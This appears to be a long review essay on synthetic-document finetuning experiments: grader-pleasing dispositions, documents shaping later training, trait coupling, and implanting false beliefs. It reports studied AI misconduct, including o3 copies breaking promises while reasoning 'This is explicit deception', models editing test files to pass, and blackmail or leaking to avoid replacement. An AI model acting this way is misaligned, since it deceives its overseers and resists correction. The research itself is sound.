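If preference tuning gave Llama a general disposition to please reward models, it should also act on biases it learns about later, as in the second row of the table. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by showing Llama several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as for bullet points, and then asking about one of the other articles. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone irrelevant, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician.

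Llama followed the reward model's preferences only slightly more than it followed others' preferences, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. The effect was stronger in an earlier model that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku with the same documents. During training, the gap between how much that model followed reward models' preferences and how much it followed everyone else's grew by 11 percentage points.

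So Llama may have learned something narrower than a wish for high scores, such as a disposition to show the habits in the Oxford study. That would explain why it showed the five held-back biases, which were in the documents, but responded only weakly to new ones. However, the second study found that a prompt is a poor way to give a model a new belief, so the test may have understated how general the disposition was.

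The model's internal activity gives some evidence that the habits have a common source. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many separate features. One feature was active where the final model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also where the training documents mentioned the Oxford study. But in the original Llama, the same feature is mostly active on chemistry and other technical text, with some activity on text about AI, so it isn't specific to reward. The finding is equally consistent with a single disposition behind all the habits and with a link to the documents that is unrelated to pleasing anyone.

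The model could also describe its habits as faults. In one conversation, the assistant explained photosynthesis, gave its efficiency both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28, and recommended some documentaries. When the user asked about the odds and the documentaries, the preference-tuned model attributed both to biases in the reward models used to train it and said these biases "do not reflect actual human preferences". The same model readily showed such habits in the tests, and in another conversation it wrote that July has 31.0 days.

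The model can criticize these habits and still have them because preference tuning rewarded the habits regardless of what the model could say about them, and gave it no reason to act on the criticism. The model may also have learned the criticism from the documents, which presented the biases as errors. Similarly, a student who says the examiner has terrible taste but writes to it anyway has no mistaken belief to correct, and she would stop writing long essays if they stopped earning marks. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether Llama would likewise give up chocolate after reading that reward models no longer favored it.

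### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, train two copies of the same model on opposite claims about what the grader rewards. One copy reads that the grader rewards list comprehensions and that a rival authority prefers the longer for-loop, while the other reads the reverse. Both then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

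In symbols, let *f* be a style, *G* the grader, *D* the rival, and *R* the share of solutions that use *f*. The measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

If the first copy used comprehensions in 90% of solutions and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 points in the grader's favour. If the documents had merely made comprehensions more popular, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near zero. A negative gap means the model followed the rival. The researchers convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting so that they can compare tasks with very different starting rates, since a style that already appears in 95% of solutions has little room to become more common.

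The researchers used three choices of Python style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The rival was users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or European Union law. The researchers included EU law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code.

In the researchers' early experiments, the documents described what one authority wanted, with no rival who wanted the opposite. They added a rival after they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation that requires list comprehensions. The model began to write comprehensions, and in its written reasoning it concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law. The researchers call this belief transfer. Because of it, every model they tried changed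 its style by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described. A model disposed to help its users might likewise adopt a style that the grader rewards because it assumes that users like it too. Once the documents state that users want the opposite, that assumption can no longer explain the change.

### Why the documents never show a model acting

The documents describe what each authority rewards or prefers, but they never describe a model acting on it. If they did, a copy could simply imitate that model, much as Qwen picked up the use of the section sign from documents about the X100.

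Keeping such passages out takes some work, because a language model writing thousands of articles about a grader's preferences will naturally mention who follows them. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) therefore recommend having a model screen the finished documents for unwanted implications about how the trained model should behave.

Both copies read about both styles, in collections that the researchers matched for length and number of documents. The collections differ only in that the authorities' names are swapped, so simple exposure to comprehensions should affect both copies alike.

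Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less compute than training on documents. Højmark and colleagues tried this and think it fails as a measurement. Models often ignored the statement unless a further instruction told them to think about it. Sometimes they took the stated conflict for a test and tried to work out what the testers wanted to see. The results also depended on where in the prompt the statement appeared. They also object that the prompt method did not show the increase during o3's training that the document method found. This objection is a little circular, because it assumes that the document method was right, but the other problems are serious enough without it.

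### The same documents, different dispositions

To check the method, the researchers made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please its users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, using tasks unrelated to the three styles. They then gave all three the same sets of documents.

On short Python problems, each version of the model followed the authority it had been trained to please. The version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap for comprehensions when the documents described the grader and the users as having conflicting preferences. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned very slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version rather than to the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training had to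 counteract that. This explanation is plausible because the training did move the model towards the users on all four tests, but a similar explanation could be given for almost any result.

This is the clearest evidence in either study that belief and disposition are separate in a model. Models with the same beliefs about who prefers what behaved differently, depending on whom they had learned to please. If the documents had directly created a preference for comprehensions, all three versions should have shown it, regardless of who the documents said preferred them. However, the researchers acknowledge that they trained these models fairly little, which probably left shallower preferences than a long run of reinforcement learning would.

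### Broken promises

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied o3. They took four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made 36 document-trained versions of each, covering every style, every pair of authorities and both directions, and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task.

The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, on average, against all three rivals. Gaps between pairs of rivals, such as users against EU law, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues point out that if the documents were making later copies more obedient to any authority they read about, the gaps between rivals would have grown as well. However, the gap between users and EU law probably grew a little, and the grader's advantage over users probably shrank on a set of coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas. The evidence also comes from a single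 run of a single family of models.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its coding task, but it can get the permissions it needs only by promising its supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents states that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swaps what the grader rewards with what the leadership insists on. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

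| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs changed very little, presumably because the model already behaved as if that were true. Learning that the grader rewards honesty, however, nearly ended the broken promises. In this, the late copy resembles Hubin's investor, who loses interest in Megamotors once she learns that its shares won't make her any money.

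In the early copy, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. This effect would be separate from any wish to please the grader, so a single copy's behaviour is weak evidence of such a wish. But both copies in each pair read about honesty, so the effect does not explain why they differed.

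These documents also come closer to describing behaviour than the documents about style do. They describe situations where a rule blocks a task, and state whether an agent is rewarded for secretly breaking the rule or for admitting that it failed. A model might copy the behaviour in such a passage, but imitation alone gives it no reason to copy what the grader rewards over what the leadership rewards.

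Some of the late copy's written reasoning fits the account well. In one case, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even when the task succeeds. It then considered how its answers usually get their scores, and decided to make the promise and use the tool anyway. It wrote "This is explicit deception" and went ahead. Højmark and colleagues say they selected this example for effect. The quantitative results are better evidence, and a second test, in which the model comes under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The difference between the effects of the two beliefs was again small early in the run and large late in it.

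### What else might explain the growing gap

When asked directly who preferred what, all four copies answered about equally well, which suggests that the late copy was not just better at remembering the documents. But the later copies mentioned the documents more often while working on tasks. On ten of the fourteen kinds of task, among the replies with the longest reasoning, the latest copy mentioned them about 11% of the time and the earliest about 1%.

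The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only replies where the model correctly recalled at least one authority's preference. The gap still grew against each rival, with an estimated probability of at least 99.7%. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest copy's replies on the same ten kinds of task, so this check is weaker than the probability makes it seem.

A more awkward finding is that the o3 copies hardly ever recalled anyone's preferences except the grader's. A model that remembers only what the grader wants will follow the grader even if it cares just as much about the leadership. In another published example, the model recalls that the grader rewards single quotation marks, doesn't mention that the leadership prefers double ones, and uses single ones throughout. The filter doesn't exclude such replies, because a reply could pass it by recalling only the grader's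 preference.

A disposition to please someone seems to affect which facts a model recalls as well as how it uses them. The version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership nearly always gave the leadership's preference correctly, but in one pairing it gave EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When the researchers retrained it on the documents about EU law alone, it got that preference right every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then reasoned about what the leadership would like to hear. If o3's disposition affects its recall in the same way, its one-sided memory is a result of its interest in the grader rather than an alternative explanation for it.

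### After training to cheat

If the gap measures a standing interest in the grader, it should be larger in models that have learned to game their graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two such models, another version of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (an open model from a Chinese company). The reinforcement learning rewarded any solution to a coding task that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files.

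Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the unmodified originals the same documents about coding style, which mention neither test files nor cheating. The gap for comprehensions, averaged across the three rivals, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi. Something the models had learned by tampering with tests carried over to the choice between a comprehension and a loop, which suggests a fairly general disposition to satisfy graders and not just a trick for passing tests.

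The difference between the two models fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted cheating more thoroughly, but it may also have other causes. The documents are all about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. Højmark and Scheurer also report that models often recall a fact from their documents when asked but fail to apply it in a task. On the promise test, for instance, only about 1% of replies from both the original Kimi and its cheating counterpart mentioned the material about catching errors. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model is only weakly disposed to act on what its grader rewards or that it did not recall the documents during the task.

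The 53-point rise in gpt-oss-120b is harder to explain away, because the documents were the same before and after the model learned to cheat. The rise must come from what the training did to the model, which began with a moderate disposition to please its grader and ended with a strong one. The documents described how to do so in both cases.

### What the grader's approval is for

The o3 and gpt-oss-120b results fit the middle column of the table well. The models did what the documents led them to believe the grader rewarded, and the models that responded most were those whose training had given them more reason to attend to a grader. These results can be explained without a new intrinsic desire for comprehensions or honesty. The late copy of o3 that kept 91% of its promises had apparently learned that honesty was rewarded.

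The researchers compared two copies but did not retrain either one on the opposite documents, so they did not show that a single model would switch back. A habit that began with a belief about the grader might persist after the model loses that belief, although these habits, unlike Llama's, had not been reinforced by reward.

Llama fits the account less well. Its five held-back habits show that a belief learned from documents can combine with a disposition learned in later training. But it responded weakly to new biases, so it is unclear whether the later training taught it to please reward models or only to follow a particular list.

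The standing disposition in o3 might be a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The measure Højmark and colleagues use would not reveal this, since a model that wants the grader's approval for any reason will do what the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possible goals. A model might care about the reward for the whole task, about having each action reinforced, or about being the model its developer chooses to deploy, regardless of the reward it gets.

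The same method could separate some of these aims if the documents described the consequences of the grader's scores rather than its preferences. One copy of the model would be trained on documents saying that the scores still shape its training, and another on documents saying that the developer now discards them. A model that values approval for its own sake should keep trying to please the grader in both cases, while one that is protecting itself from modification should stop in the second.

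Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes about its rewards and leave its preferences as they were. Their results with o3 show how much this could look like a real correction. A late copy of the model went from breaking most of its promises to keeping nearly all of them after it was given documents about what a grader rewards. Another copy, given documents that said the opposite, still broke its promises.

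## Documents that settle what later training teaches

Developers teach a model mostly by example, and a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. Suppose a new shop assistant watches the manager give refunds to ten customers, all regulars with genuine complaints. The rule may be to refund regulars, or to refund anyone with a genuine complaint. An assistant who has read the staff handbook will know which rule applies, and therefore whether to give a refund to a stranger with a genuine complaint.

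Documents can determine what a language model learns from later training examples. If they do, a test given right after training on the documents could miss their effect, because it appears only once the model has also trained on the examples.

### One taste in cheese, two values

Li and colleagues tried this with their two statements of values, which endorse the same cheeses for different reasons. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model from Meta, on documents about the affordability statement and another on documents about the American one. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant says, for example, that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. Those conversations are consistent with either value, or with just a taste for certain cheeses.

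The two copies then differed on subjects the conversations never covered. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows why this might happen. Let A be the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability, U the hypothesis that it values American things, and E the examples. Then

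p(A | E) / p(U | E) = [p(E | A) / p(E | U)] × [p(A) / p(U)].

If the cheese conversations are equally likely under both hypotheses, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the examples leave the odds unchanged. The result then depends on the last ratio, which the documents have already shifted. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the calculation is a useful guide to what the experiments found.

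There is a simpler explanation to rule out. Thousands of documents about liking American things might make a model more pro-American whatever it trains on next. In that case the cheese conversations would add nothing. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese),

where T is how often a model expresses the value. If the documents alone added 20 points, the cheese conversations alone added 5 and the two together added 40, the result would be 15 points. A result near zero means that the two kinds of training merely add up.

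Baines and colleagues tested two values on six models, which gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an effect of 16 points for American values and none for affordability. In three of the models, the documents about American values worked better without the cheese conversations. This isn't an exact replication, because they lacked some of the original data and ran each condition only once. Still, the cheese experiment is better as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it.

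### An agent about to be replaced

The evidence is stronger for a more serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* introduced simulations with fictional companies and people. In the version Li and colleagues used, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company information or endangering an employee.

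For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with little information about its situation should distrust reasoning that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two open models from Alibaba on documents about the specification, then on simple conversations in which the assistant reasons in writing and follows the specification. None of those conversations resembles running a company's email. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

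| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Documents without the conversations also fell well short of the combination. Li and colleagues write that neither half comes close to the two together. That fits Qwen2.5 but overstates the gap for Qwen3, where the conversations alone produced most of the combined effect. With enough conversations, up to 80,000, Qwen3 reached almost zero without any documents. For that model, the documents may mainly have reduced the number of conversations needed. With them, it needed about a tenth as many conversations to do equally well, or a sixtieth if the conversations left out the written reasoning.

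Baines and colleagues replicated this result. They found harmful actions in 3% and 11% of cases with the published models, and in 6% and 11% with versions they retrained themselves.

### When a few examples point the other way

Real training data contains mistakes, so some examples will contradict the value a developer has in mind. To study this, Baines and colleagues built an imaginary shipping world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk either follows a charter that shares the work among qualified crews or hires the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of clerk or the other. They then trained it on 8,192 assignments where both policies lead to the same choice of crew.

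When the two policies disagreed, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This demonstrates the effect much more clearly than the cheese example. But when the researchers replaced 164 assignments (2% of the total) with ones that favoured the opposite policy, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% in the second.

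Baines and colleagues take this to show how fragile the effect of the documents is. The formula above suggests a more charitable reading, that a sensible learner should switch policies. Always hiring the cheapest crew reproduces all 8,192 assignments, whereas following the charter gets 164 of them wrong. The other 98% fit both policies equally well, so they don't help decide between them. Still, a developer's documents will count for much less wherever even a small share of the examples contradicts them.

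The charter model's behaviour changed after training on the contrary examples, but in conversation it still recited the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before.

The replacement test gave a milder result. When Baines and colleagues reversed the assistant's response in 2% of the conversations, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, still well below the 65% measured without the documents. When they reversed the response in 20% of the conversations, the rate rose to 67%, about the same as without the documents.

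The kind of later training also mattered. In another model from Google's Gemma family, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the clerk was trained on demonstrations. When it was trained with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous assignments, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

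### Rules nobody demonstrated

Developers also hope that documents will cover situations for which they have no examples. In one experiment, the later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about them and 19% of the time if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of that gain came from documents in which a clerk works through a case. The gain shrank in both models when Baines and colleagues replaced the clerk documents about those two clauses with general descriptions.

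A second experiment had the opposite result. The researchers invented a programming language, Python 4, with odd features such as a double semicolon at the end of every line. After training on documents about the language, GLM-4.5-Air used four of its features correctly on 75% of short test problems that called for them. After further training on about a thousand programs that demonstrated four other features, it used the first four correctly on only 50%.

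Baines and colleagues found this surprising. One possible explanation is that none of the programs contained the first four features, so the model learned that Python 4 code doesn't use them. Llama may have learned to leave the chocolate out of recipes in a similar way. Examples can therefore narrow what a model learned from its documents as well as extend it.

### Whether it helps to give reasons

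If documents work by conveying the purpose of a model's training examples, documents that explain a rule should have a larger effect than documents that only state it. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. One stated the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many more specific rules and was as long as the explained version. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions on the replacement test.

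Explanations helped most with what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this appeared in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. The rates for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found no such benefit. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three versions of a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. The first version gave no reason for the rules. In the second, the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For example, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. They trained the model on documents,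 then on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded following the constitution.

The models could repeat the reasons they had learned. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited American interests. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking a rule by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The share of these requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The three trained models averaged 60% at that point and had caught up with it by step 120, with no consistent difference between the three.

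The models also all learned to argue that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". They reasoned this way before 92% of their harmful answers, while the original model did so before only 34% of its own. Models that had learned a reason for the rule did this as often as models that had not, although explanations had nearly removed the same fault in Li and colleagues' models.

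The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the misbehaviour directly, and perhaps no explanation survives that for long. They also trained only one model on each constitution. The reason they supplied is also a poor one for avoiding harm, because a model that accepts it has no objection to a crime that would never affect America's reputation. Their result shows that attaching a reason to a rule isn't enough to protect it, but it is weaker evidence about reasons that actually support the rule.

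Kutasov and colleagues studied reasons given in demonstrations rather than in documents. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant could have done something unethical to reach its goal but did not. This reduced misconduct on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its values and ethics reduced it to 3%, even though the assistant took the right action in both sets. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions.

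That may be right, but the better transcripts differed in another way. To produce them, the researchers had told the model to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so the transcripts may have taught those values as well as the habit of giving reasons. A separate collection, in which the *user* has the ethical problem and Claude gives careful advice, is more persuasive. It worked equally well with about a tenth as much text as the first transcripts, and the resulting model also did better on a wider assessment.

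### Teaching Claude its constitution

Anthropic applied the same idea to Claude's constitution, the document that describes its intended character. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on articles, blog posts and other texts about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on a generic set of conversations. The model's rate of blackmail in the simulations fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and neither they nor the conversations targeted the test.

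The researchers think that models blackmail partly because the scenario reads like the start of a thriller, and they have learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in one. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related simulation when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. If so, the stories in these documents replace one expectation about AIs with another. The stories are partly demonstrations, and a rate of 19% is still high, but the documents had a large effect without any matching examples afterwards, unlike those in most of the experiments above.

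Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the document format mattered by turning each collection into conversations in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and fabricated less about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach them that the assistant makes things up.

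Models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised the text. The evidence is fairly weak, because the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and a larger collection could improve memory and behaviour separately.

The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained when the later conversations included good, constitution-based replies, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. Although the model has been told its name, it apparently learned some of what was in the documents as knowledge about someone called Claude, and only partly applied that knowledge to itself.

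Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvement would last by giving reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents. They report that the versions that began better aligned kept their lead throughout. This was an easy test, because the rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. When OpenAI tested other documents about well-behaved AI, using rewards for capability and no safety training, it found little lasting benefit outside two-option questions. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded behaviour that conflicted with the trained character, which survived only outside the rewarded behaviour. For instance, after learning to cheat on coding tasks, their models still gamed written tasks about half as often as the original.

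From Haiku 4.5 onward, no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in these simulations, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The improvement can't all be attributed to the documents, because Anthropic also changed much else in the training and trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios very like the test.

Some of the documents Anthropic tried stated that AIs that follow the constitution in one respect also follow it in others. Kutasov and colleagues call the intended result a web of correlations. If a model has learned that honesty and restraint go together, training it to be honest might make it more restrained too.

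### Two traits in one character

Associations of this kind can also connect traits that nobody wants connected. For *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues wrote a thousand documents about each of three fictional characters. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends. Quanquer, an alien, studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

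The documents included encyclopedia entries, news stories and excerpts from novels, none of them about the model itself. The researchers mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, on documents about one character at a time. Afterwards, in 100 replies for each case, the models never told users to drop their friends, announced a plan to conquer humanity or named the acacia as their favourite tree.

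The researchers then trained the models on a thousand questions and answers showing only the harmless first trait. For Ducky, these were short scientific explanations in the voice of a rubber duck, with nothing about friendship. The second trait then also appeared, in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the character and the model. Models given the same training without the documents showed the first trait but never the second.

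Training on something similar did not have this effect. After the documents about Ducky, Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen to explain science like Mickey Mouse or like a schoolteacher, and it discouraged friendships in 4% and 0% of replies, respectively. After the documents about Quanquer, they trained it to like chemistry or artificial intelligence, and it produced plans of conquest in 10% and 0%. The equivalent figures for Acaciawl, after training to prefer eagles or cats, were 9% and 0%, but these are less informative because the documents may have taught the model to make that distinction. The instructions for writing them included the claim that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. The instructions for the other two characters included no comparable claim.

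Marks and colleagues' persona selection model explains these results well. The documents introduce a character, Ducky, with two traits, but they don't have to say that the model is Ducky. When the training examples show the Assistant talking like a rubber duck, it becomes more likely that the Assistant is that sort of character, so the model takes on the other trait too. Examples in a voice like Mickey Mouse's provide no evidence that the Assistant is Ducky.

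Training a model on one trait can also give it a third trait that the documents link to the first only through a second. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents, which never mention Ducky or rubber ducks, about someone who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After training only on the duck voice, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of replies. The third traits for Quanquer and Acaciawl, a wish to build a gigantic structure around the star Polaris and a love of the Korean city of Gumi, appeared in 71% and 100% of replies. A check of all 8,098 documents found none that linked the first trait directly to the third.

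Balesni and colleagues' models, by contrast, could not combine facts from separate documents unless they wrote out the steps. The tasks differ enough that the results need not conflict. Training on the duck voice could have brought out the hostility to friendship first, and that hostility could then have led to the whisky, so the model may never have had to recall two facts in a row.

The connection did not always work in both directions. Training on the love of acacias brought out the love of owls, and training on conquest brought out the interest in quantum mechanics, both in nearly every reply. But when Qwen was trained on discouraging friendships, it never talked like a duck. The researchers note that those training replies were in plain prose, which may have taught Qwen not to talk that way.

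The test questions for Quanquer and Acaciawl were only about the model's goals and favourite things, so they measured the model's descriptions of itself. Nobody tested whether it would act to conquer humanity. Ducky is better evidence about behaviour, because telling a lonely user to give up a friend is itself a harmful act.

### Documents that keep two lessons apart

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to use documents for the opposite purpose, to stop a bad trait from spreading along with a good one. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents that gave the new token a meaning. In these documents, the token marks a quarantine in which AIs may misbehave for the sake of research, while behaving normally everywhere else.

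The model next trained on replies that gave dangerous advice about health, money and extreme sports and also had a harmless peculiarity, such as being in German. Every training prompt contained the new token. When the researchers removed the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained on the same prompts but without the documents. On broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless peculiarities still spread to the other tests to some degree, so the documents had affected which of the trained behaviors appeared in new settings.

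The separation was far from complete. Prompts resembling those used in training brought back some of the misconduct even without the token, and the method did not work reliably in smaller and larger models of the same family. Instructing the model to give dangerous advice during training, then dropping the instruction afterwards, worked at least as well. So O'Brien and colleagues have shown that documents can influence what spreads, but not that developers should rely on them. Jose and Stastny had less success when they tried to use documents to break an association that a model already had.

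### Acquiring a disposition that does not show

After reading about Ducky, Qwen discouraged no friendships, but it may already have acquired a disposition to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems to be necessary for it to have its dispositions; a glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

Hahm and colleagues' experiments with prompts suggest that Qwen was in this position. They instructed the model to be a cheerful rubber duck, without mentioning friendship or training it further. It then told users to give up their friends in about 45% of replies, while the same instruction had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents. Qwen had the same weights as when it scored 0% on the first test, which did not include the instruction. The documents had already given it a disposition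 to discourage friendships when told to be a rubber duck.

Further training is different because it changes the weights, much as reheating a glass can make it brittle. Werner (2022), following the philosopher Barbara Vetter, calls a disposition to acquire another disposition an iterated disposition. For example, Anna can't lift 100 pounds now, but she could become able to by working out. Similarly, Qwen had a disposition to become hostile to friendship if someone trained it to talk like a duck, and GLM-4.5-Air had one to become a charter-following clerk if trained on ambiguous assignments.

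Iterated dispositions are common. Almost any model will discourage friendships if it trains on a thousand examples of doing so. When Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen this way, it discouraged friendships in every reply. The original Qwen was therefore already disposed to acquire this behaviour before it trained on the documents about Ducky. The documents changed which training would produce the behaviour. For a model that had not trained on the documents, learning to talk like a duck had no effect on its advice about friends.

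A claim that a model acquired a disposition from documents is therefore incomplete unless it states what further training or prompt brings the disposition out, and how the same training or prompt affects a model that never read the documents. By that standard, the documents about Ducky clearly had an effect on Qwen. It is harder to say whether they gave it a new disposition or only a belief about how certain characters behave, combined with a text predictor's existing tendency to keep a character consistent, because either would lead the model to give the same advice to the same lonely user.

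## Whether the model believes the documents, and whether belief is enough

Most of the documents in these experiments are false, so by Brandt's standard a model trained on them is misinformed and, at best, convinced. A defender of the experiments could reply that a convinced agent is just as useful for testing the theory, because a false belief guides action in the same way as a true one. But that reply works only if the documents convince the model.

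### How researchers test a belief

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of situations. They wrote twelve pairs of "universe contexts", each pair giving a true and a false account of a topic, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on about 40,000 documents based on one of the false accounts. They then asked it questions about the topic, the easiest of which were multiple choice. In the hardest test, they showed the model both accounts and asked it to reason about which was more likely to be true.

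Whether the models believed a claim depended on how plausible it was. They generally accepted false news, such as a report that twelve countries were bidding to host the 2034 football World Cup (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). They were much less likely to accept claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as the claim that the answers to sums depend on where you are. On the hardest test, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false lowered its belief only slightly, and further training on unrelated mathematics did not lower it.

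Slocum and colleagues set harder tests and compared three ways of implanting a claim in Llama 3.3 70B: editing the model's weights directly, training it on documents, and putting the claim in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions that Claude wrote. In some tests, they asked about distant consequences of the claim. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they asked the model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The prompted and document-trained models both used the false claim in such tasks, but the directly edited models mostly did not.

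The prompted and document-trained models began to differ when another model debated them over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained models usually kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models trained to believe whatever facts their prompt lists held those facts more firmly than ordinary prompted models did, but also gave way under repeated push-back.

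Longer reasoning also made little difference to what the document-trained models believed. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered, and it kept the implanted claims about as often as when it answered at once. They also found that the model rarely reversed any conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning, true or false. It may therefore have kept the claims because it never properly reconsidered them, rather than because it firmly believed them.

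Researchers can also test for belief with a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. However, they did the same for the prompted models, which abandoned the claims in debate, so passing this test is weak evidence that a model believes the claims.

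In a stricter version, Slocum and colleagues also trained the probe on implanted claims. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, trained a probe to separate true from false on every topic but one, and tested it on the remaining topic. The table combines these results with those from the challenges to the larger model.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Survives challenge | Probe can tell it is false |
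| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | No |
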